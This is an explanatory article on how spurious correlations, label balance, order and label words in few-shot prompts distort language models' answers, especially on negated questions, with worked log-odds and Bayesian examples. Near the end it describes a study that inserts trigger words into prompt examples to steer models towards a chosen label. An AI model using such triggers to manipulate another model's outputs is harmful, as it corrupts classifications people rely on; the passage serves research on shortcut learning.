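# Spurious correlations in few-shot prompts and their effect on language models' handling of negation

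## Few-shot prompts, spurious correlations and negation

A few-shot prompt shows a language model several solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. People use such prompts for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative or answering multiple-choice questions, because a few examples can make retraining the model unnecessary. The examples usually contain regularities their writer did not intend. One label may be more common than the other, or all the examples with a given label may share a word or punctuation mark, and the model's answers can follow these regularities instead of the task. The answers can also follow word associations the model learned in training. Both kinds of error are easy to see in questions with a negation word such as "not", because that one word reverses the correct answer while leaving the rest of the question almost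 unchanged.

Recent models still make such errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions in plain and negated form, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They counted only the questions a model had answered correctly in plain form. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the negated versions got the same answer ("Madrid" in this example). The share was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models.

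### How a language model scores an answer

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

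For a question with fixed options, the experimenter need not let the model write anything. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, compared how probable each option was as a continuation of the prompt and took the most probable one as the model's answer. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, also rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options sum to one. For two options, A and B, the comparison then comes down to a single number, the log-odds:

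log-odds of B over A = log( P(B) / P(A) )

Log-odds of zero mean that A and B are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a value of 1 means B is about 2.7 times as probable as A, and −1 means the reverse. When each option is a single token, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, because the two probabilities have the same divisor, which cancels. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure how far a word like "not" moves a model from one answer towards another.

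Options of unequal length are harder to compare because the probability of a sequence is a product that shrinks with every added token. For most tasks, the GPT-3 paper therefore compared likelihood per token. On three datasets, it instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:" with no question. This removes the advantage of strings that are probable whatever the question. Calibration similarly estimates a model's label bias and subtracts it from the answer scores.

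### Few-shot prompts and in-context learning

The GPT-3 paper named its settings after the number of solved examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt holds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, which could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same in all these settings, whereas fine-tuning changes them, usually with thousands of labelled examples or more. Adapting to a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes few-shot prompting as supplying a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. Each solved pair is a prompt example (many papers call it a "demonstration"), its answer is the label, and the unsolved item at the end is the query.

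Prompt examples often improve accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Some of the benefit has little to do with knowledge. In the LAMBADA test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, the prompt does not indicate that the answer must be a single final word, so the model gives some probability to continuations that would extend the passage. Few-shot examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, although a single example lowered it to 72.5%. The model evidently took the form of the answer from the examples, as the experimenters intended, but a prompt does not distinguish the patterns its writer wants the model to use from accidental ones.

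Researchers disagree about what in-context learning consists of. The GPT-3 paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and later accounts liken the process to Bayesian inference or to gradient descent. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) models it as a change in the log-odds of each hypothesis about the structure behind a context. The log-odds start at a prior term b, which is negative if the hypothesis is initially unlikely, and evidence then raises them, but less than proportionally to the context length N. They reach zero at N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), where γ sets the strength of the evidence and α how quickly its growth slows. With the invented values b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, N\* is 9. The paper proposes that complex hypotheses start from a lower prior. It studied the learning of graphs, but if the proposal also holds for ordinary prompts,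 a simple rule about punctuation could need fewer examples than a complex rule about meaning.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Here is a small sentiment prompt, adapted from He He's talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022). The last row is the query.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Riveting film of the highest calibre! | Positive |
| Boring as hell. | Negative |
| Definitely worth the watch! | Positive |
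| Thank God I didn't go to the cinema. | Negative |
| A true story told perfectly! | Positive |
| I wanted to give up in the first hour... | Negative |
| Complete waste of two hours of my time! | ? |

Two rules fit all six examples. One labels a review Positive if it recommends the film, the other if it ends in an exclamation mark. They give opposite answers to the query. Sixty more reviews of the same sort would not help to choose between them, but a single angry review that ends in an exclamation mark and is labelled Negative would rule out the punctuation rule.

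The link between exclamation marks and the label Positive is a spurious correlation because the feature occurs with the label in the examples, or in training data, but does not determine the label in the task. A shortcut is a decision rule based on such a correlation, and the cue is the surface feature the rule uses. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. They distinguish shortcuts a model learned in training from those it picks up from the examples in the prompt, and add that the first kind can make the second easier to acquire.

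One can find out which of two rules a model follows by testing it on items where the rules give different answers. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt held 16 examples, eight per label, in which two features predicted the label equally well. The researchers then measured how often the answers to 1,200 further items matched each feature, where 50% would mean no preference. On film and restaurant reviews, both versions generally followed sentiment rather than features such as final punctuation or length. A cue can still lower accuracy even when it isn't the feature the model mainly follows. In experiments reported by He, GPT-3 did worse on reviews that broke the pattern than on reviews that fitted it, and the gap narrowed when the labels were the words "Positive"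 and "Negative" instead of the digits 1 and 0.

An exclamation mark is irrelevant to sentiment, and a model can safely ignore it. The word "not" is a different sort of cue. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to an example that has both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place.
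- The probability of sufficiency applies to an example that has neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

They define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. An exclamation mark has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity, because removing it from "The film is not good" reverses the verdict, but low on sufficiency, because "The film is not boring" isn't a criticism. By this definition "not" is a spurious cue for a negative review, even though readers need it to understand the review. A narrower usage, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes, reserves the term for correlations without a direct causal explanation and would exclude "not". The broader definition is more useful for studying negation because it covers the error of treating "not"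 as enough to determine the label. It also means that a remedy that makes a model ignore a spurious cue may do no harm when the cue is punctuation but severely impair the model's handling of negation when the cue is "not".

### Negation words and their scope

English expresses negation with words such as "not", "never" and "no" and with affixes such as the "un-" in "unable". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, compiled a list of 214 English negation expressions: 167 words with a negating affix, 36 other single words and 11 phrases such as "no longer". According to earlier counts that they cite, negation occurs in over 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversation and about 9% in Wikipedia. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written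 as a prefix or with "not".

The effect of a negation word depends on its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "the person who was at the talk wasn't happy" with "the person who wasn't at the talk was happy". The word "wasn't" negates being happy in the first sentence and being at the talk in the second. Both sentences contain the same words, so a rule that only checks whether a negation word is present cannot tell them apart.

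Many experiments on negation use natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues presented a corpus of 570,152 such pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). In one pair, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport".

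The scope of a negation can decide the label in this task. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) pairs the premise "She didn't promise to help him" with the hypothesis "She promised not to help him". The correct label is neutral, because she may have made no promise at all.

### A simple sum for the log-odds

A rough picture helps in following how the various influences on an answer combine. It treats the log-odds as a sum:

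log-odds of an answer ≈ evidence from meaning + pull from the prompt's labels and format + pull from word association

There is some basis for this kind of addition. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined how models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components inside the model respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. "Italy" gets support from both and scores highest, even where neither source would have been enough alone. A training method in He's talk uses a similar sum. It multiplies the probabilities from a predictor that uses only spurious features by those from a second predictor, which amounts to adding their logarithms.

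The question "A beagle is not a type of ___", with the options A. dog and B. pigeon, comes from NeQA, a dataset made by inserting "not" into existing multiple-choice questions. It illustrates what McKenzie and colleagues call a distractor task, an easy task that resembles the real one. Here the easy task is to connect beagles with dogs, and the real task is to answer the negated question. Suppose the question follows a few prompt examples, most of which have the answer A. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and positive values favour B.

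| | "is not a type of" | "is a type of" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from meaning | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Pull from labels and format | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Pull from word association | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Log-odds of B (pigeon) over A (dog) | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| Probability of B | 29% | 2% |
| Correct answer | B | A |

A model can answer wrongly even when "not" has a large effect on its scores. In this made-up case, "not" moves the log-odds by 3, which multiplies the odds of "pigeon" by about 20, but the model still answers "dog". Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. A negation word usually shifted the scores in the right direction, yet the models often produced completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

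The sum also separates errors that need different remedies. Removing the pull from labels and format brings the log-odds of "pigeon" over "dog" to −0.5, so the answer is still "dog". Swapping the options, so that "pigeon" stands under A, leaves the question unchanged but makes the pull towards A favour "pigeon". The log-odds become 1.5 + 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.1, which is close to even odds.

The picture is a simplification, and it is weakest for negation. Suppose that every word in the question added a fixed amount to the log-odds of "pigeon" over "dog". The word "not" would then have to raise those log-odds after "A beagle is" and lower them after "A rock dove is", which no fixed amount can do. As Zhou and colleagues point out, "not" can apply to any concept and so carries no information of its own about the answer; a model has to combine it with the phrase that it negates. In the sum, this combining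 happens inside the term for meaning, before the terms are added. The terms may not be independent either, since prompt examples may alter how strongly a model relies on its word associations.

### Why negation is a revealing test

In "A beagle is a type of ___", the meaning and the word association both favour "dog", so a correct answer does not show which one produced it. Inserting "not" changes which answer the meaning favours but leaves the animal, the options, their letters and the prompt examples unchanged. The plain and negated questions form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. Any rule that uses only the unchanged cues gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets exactly one of them right.

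If a model ignores "not" and answers 95% of plain two-option questions correctly, it will answer 5% of the negated versions correctly. A model that knew nothing about the subject and guessed would score about 50% on both. Accuracy far below chance on negated questions is thus a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but is answering as if "not" were absent.

An average score can hide a failure to handle negation. She et al. built sets of six related inference problems in which the negation words change the correct label in two cases and don't affect it in the other four. A rule that ignores negation scores 66% on their test because it gets only those two cases wrong.

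## How the labels of the examples pull the answer

The labels of the prompt examples add to the second term in the sum above, the pull from labels and format, which favours the same option with or without "not". *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three sources of this pull in GPT-3: majority label bias, recency bias and common token bias. Most later work starts from these three.

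### Three label biases in GPT-3

The researchers began with the problem that GPT-3's accuracy varied greatly from prompt to prompt. They took ten sets of four film-review sentences, each labeled Positive or Negative, and tried every order of each set on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. Changing only the order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. To find the cause, they varied the balance and order of the labels and counted how often the model answered Positive on a test set with equal numbers of both labels.

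Majority label bias is a model's tendency to answer with the most frequent label in the prompt. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label. The bias also appeared in questions without fixed options. When the model completed statements of fact such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from one of the four prompt examples, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

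Recency bias is the tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt. After two Positive examples followed by two Negative ones, GPT-3 mostly answered Negative. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, nearly 90% of its answers were Negative, so in this case the last label had more influence than the majority label.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to favour answers that appear often in its training text. The DBPedia test had the same number of items for every topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, the frequency of a label's name had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it.

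Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect was usually to shift all the answers in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 called many negative reviews positive. Raising the probability required for a Positive answer from 0.5 to 0.68 increased accuracy to 94%. The model had separated good reviews from bad ones, but the dividing line was off by about 0.75 in log-odds.

A shift of that size can change the answer to a negated question without changing the answer to its plain version. In the invented beagle example, the log-odds of "pigeon" over "dog" without any pull from labels were −0.5 with "not" and −3.5 without it. If the prompt examples add 0.75 in favour of "pigeon", the values become +0.25 and −2.75, and the model answers both questions correctly, even though it handles "not" no better than before. If the examples had favoured "dog" instead, the model would have failed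 the negated question by a wider margin. A score on negated questions can therefore partly reflect which label was common, or last, in the prompt.

### Order and label words in other models

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found no rule for ordering examples that carried over between models, though recency bias might suggest a simple one. They tested all 24 orders of four review sentences, two per label, on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. One order that gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down.

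The ranking of the six possible sequences of two Positive and two Negative labels also differed between models, with no visible pattern. If all the models had shared one recency bias, the rankings should have agreed much better. With most of the bad orders, one label dominated the model's answers. Order thus seems to affect accuracy largely through label bias, but the direction of the bias varies with the model and the examples.

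The effect persists in newer models, though its typical size looks smaller. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and the commercial model GPT-5 nano. When the same examples were reordered, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.3 points when different examples were chosen. These figures aren't directly comparable with the extremes from 2021, because a standard deviation describes typical variation and the newer prompts held between 8 and 28 examples.

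The idea of common token bias needs more revision. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave models eight examples with alternating labels, so that neither label had a majority. When the labels were "yes" and "no", Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base answered "yes" to all 200 queries. The label words made a large difference even when the reviews stayed the same. With "strong" for positive and "weak" for negative, both models gave the two labels in roughly equal numbers and did the task. With "kind" and "cruel", they answered "kind" at least 99% of the time.

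Word frequency explains little of this. Among 14 cases where a model collapsed onto one label and the two label words differed clearly in frequency, it favored the more common word in only seven. The model's preference before it saw any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of the collapse in 33 of 45 cases. So a model can start with a strong preference for one label word, for reasons other than frequency, and a balanced set of examples may not remove it. Such a preference could bias the results of negation tests that ask for Yes or No.

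The length of a label also affects how often a model chooses it. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that Llama 3.1 chose short topic labels such as "Sports" too often. Comparing labels by their average likelihood per token, as the GPT-3 paper did, created a different bias, towards labels with a predictable ending. For example, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the average for the whole label.

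### Random labels and identical labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that wrong labels often do little damage, which is surprising if models follow the labels in the prompt so closely. They tested six models, each with two scoring methods, on classification and multiple-choice tasks from 26 datasets. A prompt normally held 16 examples. When they replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, scores fell by between 0 and 5 points.

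Replacing the labels with random English words did more harm, lowering performance by 5 to 16 points when the model scored the labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out. Pairing each input with its correct label mattered much less.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested another kind of wrong prompt. The main task was to label short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". All eight prompt examples had the label "cat", and the query described a dog. Six base models (models trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions) with 0.8 to 8 billion weights got at most 12% of such queries right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Several of the balanced-label scores are barely above chance, so the clearest case is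 Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%. Liu also tested three of the models with the labels positive and negative, hot and cold, and big and small, and got similar results. Pythia-1B also scored 0% on a negation task, and calibration did not raise that score.

The two studies are compatible because Liu's prompts showed only one answer, while almost all of Min and colleagues' prompts with random labels showed both. With two possible labels and 16 separate random draws, the chance that all 16 match is 2 × (1/2)^16, or 1 in 32,768. The two answers usually appeared in similar numbers, so the model had to choose between them based on the meaning of the query.

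A four-animal version of Liu's task shows the difference in one experiment. The table gives the probability of "dog" when the query describes a dog.

| Labels of the eight examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 32.7% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Random | 22.5% | 46.1% | 31.2% |
| All "cat" | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Only "cat", "bird" and "fish" | 3.5% | 34.5% | 40.9% |

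Random labels did some harm here, especially to Qwen3-8B, but far less than identical labels did. They can also do more harm when there are more examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave the model GPT-J up to 40 examples, and its accuracy was 15 points lower with 40 random labels than with 40 correct ones.

In two-label tasks, one example with the other label can make a large difference to accuracy. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dog queries right when seven of the eight examples had the label "cat", and 0% when all eight did. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell more gradually as the number of "cat" labels rose.

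Liu then replaced the animal names with nonsense words. Four models gave the new labels, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", a combined 42% to 67% of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. The last row of the table contradicts the strict form of this claim, since two of the three models gave "dog" over a third of the probability when no example had that label. They seem to have extended the list from "cat", "bird" and "fish" to another animal, which they couldn't do from "foo" and "vex".

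The effect may be weaker in ordinary chat use. Two instruction-tuned models lost 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them plain text. With a chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 18 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its template, instead did better with identical labels than with balanced ones. Two models with different results are too few to establish a general rule about chat systems.

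### How a model copies a label

A likely mechanism for these effects is copying by attention heads. The networks behind these models, called transformers, process text in a stack of layers, and an attention head is a component of a layer that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later reaches A again. The pair then works as follows:

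1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B carries a record that A came before.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer matches the current token against these records and attends to the position of B.
3. The later head, called the induction head, raises the logit of B, which makes B more likely to come next.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model with only two layers, each with one attention head, that learns to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels.

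In a few-shot prompt, the same marker, such as "Answer:", usually comes before every label. An induction head that matches this marker at the end of the query will attend to all the earlier labels. If it increases support for each label in proportion to its attention to that position, a label that occurs more often gets more support, which would produce majority label bias. Stronger attention to later positions would produce recency bias. This explanation is plausible but goes beyond the direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from small models and showed that induction heads cause much of the in-context learning in those models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. They also found that some induction heads match tokens that are similar rather than identical.

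Halawi and colleagues looked for heads of this kind that copy wrong answers. In their prompts, each class always had the same wrong label; for instance, all the vegetables might be labeled "sport". They tracked how the answer formed with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to the values in earlier layers. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect labels up to about layer 13, then diverged. With incorrect labels, the full model scored 37.4% on average. Removing everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%, and removing only the attention heads after that layer raised it to 47.6%.

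Some of these late heads attended to the labels of examples from the same class as the query and raised the probability of those labels. For the query "beet", such a head attended to the label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic". The researchers called them false induction heads. Switching off the five strongest ones in GPT-J closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels, averaged over 14 datasets, and hardly affected the results with correct labels. Switching off five random heads had little effect. More than half of the gap remained, so other components must contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two more groups of heads involved in processing false examples.

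Liu found a similar sequence when every example had the label "cat". In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed "dog" as the more likely answer for nearly all the dog queries at layers 9 to 11, but that share fell to 0% by layer 14. Liu infers that the model works out the correct answer in its middle layers and later layers override it. Two details weaken this inference. The share also fell with balanced labels, from about 100% to 49%, so identical labels don't explain all of the drop. And because the test used queries about dogs, a constant bias towards "dog" in the middle layers could have produced the same results.

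Stronger evidence about where the labels take effect comes from activation patching. This method runs a model on one prompt, replaces some of its internal values with those from another prompt, and measures how far the answer moves towards the other prompt's answer. Liu ran Pythia-1B on prompts with eight "cat" labels and inserted attention outputs from prompts with balanced, correct labels. Replacing these outputs in three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% that the balanced prompts gave. Liu reports that this recovered 98.4% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 112%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was spread more widely, and patching five layers recovered 89%.

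These figures show that attention in a few layers can carry nearly the whole effect of the labels to the answer, but not that a few heads are solely responsible. In Pythia-1B, values from only four heads recovered 87.6% of the gap, but switching those heads off did not weaken the pull towards "cat", apparently because other heads then carry the effect instead.

### Copying or inference?

A model could also give the repeated label because it reasonably inferred a rule from the examples. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with several possible rules and updates their probabilities as it reads the examples. One possible rule is that the answer is always "cat". Eight "cat" labels in a row support that rule, so the learner may answer "cat" to a description of a dog without copying anything. The collapse in accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether a model is copying or inferring.

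Several of Liu's other results don't separate them either:

- The sudden drop between seven and eight "cat" labels fits inference well. A single "dog" label refutes the rule that the answer is always "cat", and removing that label makes the rule possible again.
- Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should find varied nonsense labels uninformative and return to sensible answers. But the examples are direct evidence about which words serve as answers, and a learner that saw only "foo", "bar" and the like would have little reason to expect "dog".
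- Liu also argues that no Bayesian learner would compute the correct answer and then discard it. Bayesian inference constrains the final probabilities, however, and a network could work out the meaning of the query first and combine it with the evidence from the labels later.

The most informative result is that an example's effect can depend on its position. Liu put one correctly labelled "dog" example among seven "cat" examples. Placing it last, just before the query, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing it first had no effect. A learner that treats the examples as independent evidence for one fixed rule would draw the same conclusion from both prompts, because they contain the same examples. A model that copied labels, giving extra weight to recent ones, would answer the two prompts differently. The earlier finding that GPT-3 mostly answered Negative after three Positive examples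 and one Negative is also consistent with such copying. But the effect of position doesn't rule out every kind of inference, because a learner that expected the rule to change partway through a text would also have reason to trust the latest example most.

### A model used as a judge

The labels of prompt examples can also distort evaluations of other models. Researchers often use one language model as a judge, which decides whether another model's answer agrees with a reference answer. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers the same and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt, each ending in the verdict Yes or No. For comparison, two people assessed 200 answers from each of two datasets, and a language model settled their disagreements. The table shows the share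 of answers accepted.

| Yes verdicts among the four examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When the prompt's three examples all had Yes verdicts, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. Three No verdicts did not lower the rate. Most of the extra acceptances were mistakes. On NExT-QA, the judge with three Yes verdicts wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

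Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards Yes, so examples labelled Yes strengthened this bias while examples labelled No only cancelled it. Their figures give this explanation little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases. They also did not record the log-odds of Yes over No, which would have shown whether examples labelled No shifted the scores without changing the verdicts.

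The study's main limit is that it used only one skewed set of examples in each direction. The set with three Yes verdicts also had a different mix of question types from the others, and the order of examples in each set was fixed, so the last label may have contributed to the effect. The result is good evidence that examples can make a judge far too lenient, but weak evidence that they can't make one too strict.

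Unequal label counts may also hurt other models in similar tasks. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen3.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B to assess steps of reasoning, using prompts whose examples had unequal label counts. A statistical predictor that learned from the same examples scored 14.5 points higher on average, on a measure that weights each label equally. This gap is only indirect evidence of majority label bias, because the predictor also did better than few-shot prompting in the study's wider comparisons.

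## How incidental features of correct examples become rules

Majority label bias and recency bias depend on which labels a prompt contains and in what order. A prompt with balanced, correct labels can also mislead a model if its examples contain a spurious correlation that does not hold for the query. McKenzie and colleagues list such misleading examples among four causes of inverse scaling, where performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or train with more compute. Their evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022 for tasks that show this pattern. Two of the eleven winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, use correct but misleading examples.

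### Ten bets that fit two rules

In Hindsight Neglect, a dataset by an anonymous entrant, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The correct answer is Y if the bet's expected value is positive and N if it is negative. Expected value is the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. Each prompt has ten solved examples before the query. Here are two examples and a query from the dataset.

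| | Bet | Expected value | What happened | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of earning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | N |
| Example | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of earning $250 | +$173.50 | Earned $250 | Y |
| Query | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of earning $5 | −$46.70 | Earned $5 | N |

The bet in the query has an expected value of 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.7, so taking it was a mistake even though it paid off. In all ten examples, however, people won money on the good bets and lost money on the bad ones. A model could get every example right by answering Y whenever the person won, but that rule gives Y for the query, which is wrong.

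Such a prompt can arise by chance. If each bet has a 90% chance of turning out the way its expected value suggests, the probability that ten bets picked at random all do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

It is debatable whether a model that answers Y has made a mistake. In a comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers' announcement of the first winners, one reader argued that both rules fit the examples and that most people would probably judge the bet by its result. The organisers replied that human annotators had agreed with the dataset's labels 100% of the time, but accepted that many people might do the task "wrong" and that clearer instructions could improve it. The annotators' agreement shows that the question has a recognisable right answer, but not that the ten examples help anyone find it.

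### Why more examples of the same kind don't help

A short calculation shows what the examples contribute. By Bayes' rule, a learner choosing between two rules should update its odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(labels if the first rule holds) / P(labels if the second rule holds)

Suppose the two rules are "judge by expected value" and "judge by outcome", and a label agrees with the true rule 95% of the time. When a bet's outcome matches its expected value, both rules predict the same label, so each gives the observed label a probability of 0.95. For ten such bets, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.95)^10 = 1. These bets don't change the odds between the rules, and neither would a hundred more, so the learner keeps whatever preference it had before reading the examples.

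The next example is a bet that somebody won despite its negative expected value, and its correct label is N. This label has a probability of 0.95 under the expected-value rule and 0.05 under the outcome rule, a ratio of 19. The table is for a learner that starts with invented odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the outcome rule.

| Examples | Odds, expected value to outcome | Probability of answering Y to the query |
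|---|---|---|
| Ten matching bets | 1 to 4 | 77% |
| Ten matching bets and one mismatch | 19 to 4 | 21% |

One mismatch may not be enough if the learner's assumed rate of label errors is high. If labels agree with the true rule only 70% of the time, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the outcome rule remains favored until there is a second mismatch.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) reports a supporting experiment in which GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before answering Hindsight Neglect queries. When the outcome matched the expected value in every example, 47.6% of the model's answers were wrong, compared with 13.2% when it matched in only half of them. The labels were correct in both cases. Because half the examples in the second case were mismatches, the result doesn't show how much a single mismatch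 would reduce errors.

Suppose all the examples in a few-shot prompt are plain questions like "A beagle is a type of ___". The rules "answer the question" and "choose the word most closely associated with the subject" both fit every example, but they give opposite answers when the query contains "not". Using only negated examples would create the reverse problem, because "choose the less closely associated word" would fit them all. The examples can rule out both shortcuts only if they include plain and negated questions.

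### Repetitive Algebra

In Hindsight Neglect, all the examples support a wrong rule. Repetitive Algebra, which Tom Tseng submitted to the same contest, includes one exception, and that exception is what misleads models. The prompt has nine equations with the solution 39, such as "Suppose 73 = a + 34", then one with the solution 35, and then the query. The model has to choose between 39 and 35. In the contest's sample prompt, the query is "Suppose -11 = c + -50", so the correct answer is 39.

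A model that solves the equation answers 39, and so does a model that copies the most frequent answer. Only a model that copies the latest answer chooses 35. This makes high accuracy hard to interpret, because a small model that can't do the arithmetic may still score well by copying the most frequent answer. If a larger model copies the latest answer, its accuracy falls even though its arithmetic may be better. The sample prompt has another cue for 35, because the 35 example and the query both use the letter c, while the nine earlier equations use a.

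On Repetitive Algebra, recency bias grew with model size in some series, but there was no general trend. McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy fell with size in GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models, and they describe the larger models' recency bias as surprisingly strong. In Google's PaLM series, accuracy rose with size, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. Chua and colleagues found no effect on GPT-3.5 when it reasoned before answering.

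### Inserted words and sentences

The contest tasks use cues that belong to the problem, such as the outcome of a bet. A cue that has nothing to do with the task can work too. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, inserted a trigger into prompt examples, either a common word such as "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." Their procedure had three steps:

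1. Choose a target label, such as Positive, and add the trigger to the end of every example with that label.
2. Add the same trigger to test items whose correct label is the other one, such as negative reviews.
3. Compare accuracy on these items with accuracy on the original test items and prompts.

The experiments used four examples per prompt and tested two GPT-2 models and four OPT models (open base models from Meta) on three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts. The larger GPT-2 model did worst. On one set of film reviews, its accuracy fell from 63% to 22% with the trigger word, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The trigger did little harm when it could not serve as a shortcut. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when the trigger was only in the prompt, and by less than 4 when it was only in the test items.

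Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but the trend is less clear when their results for the OPT models are averaged over the four datasets.

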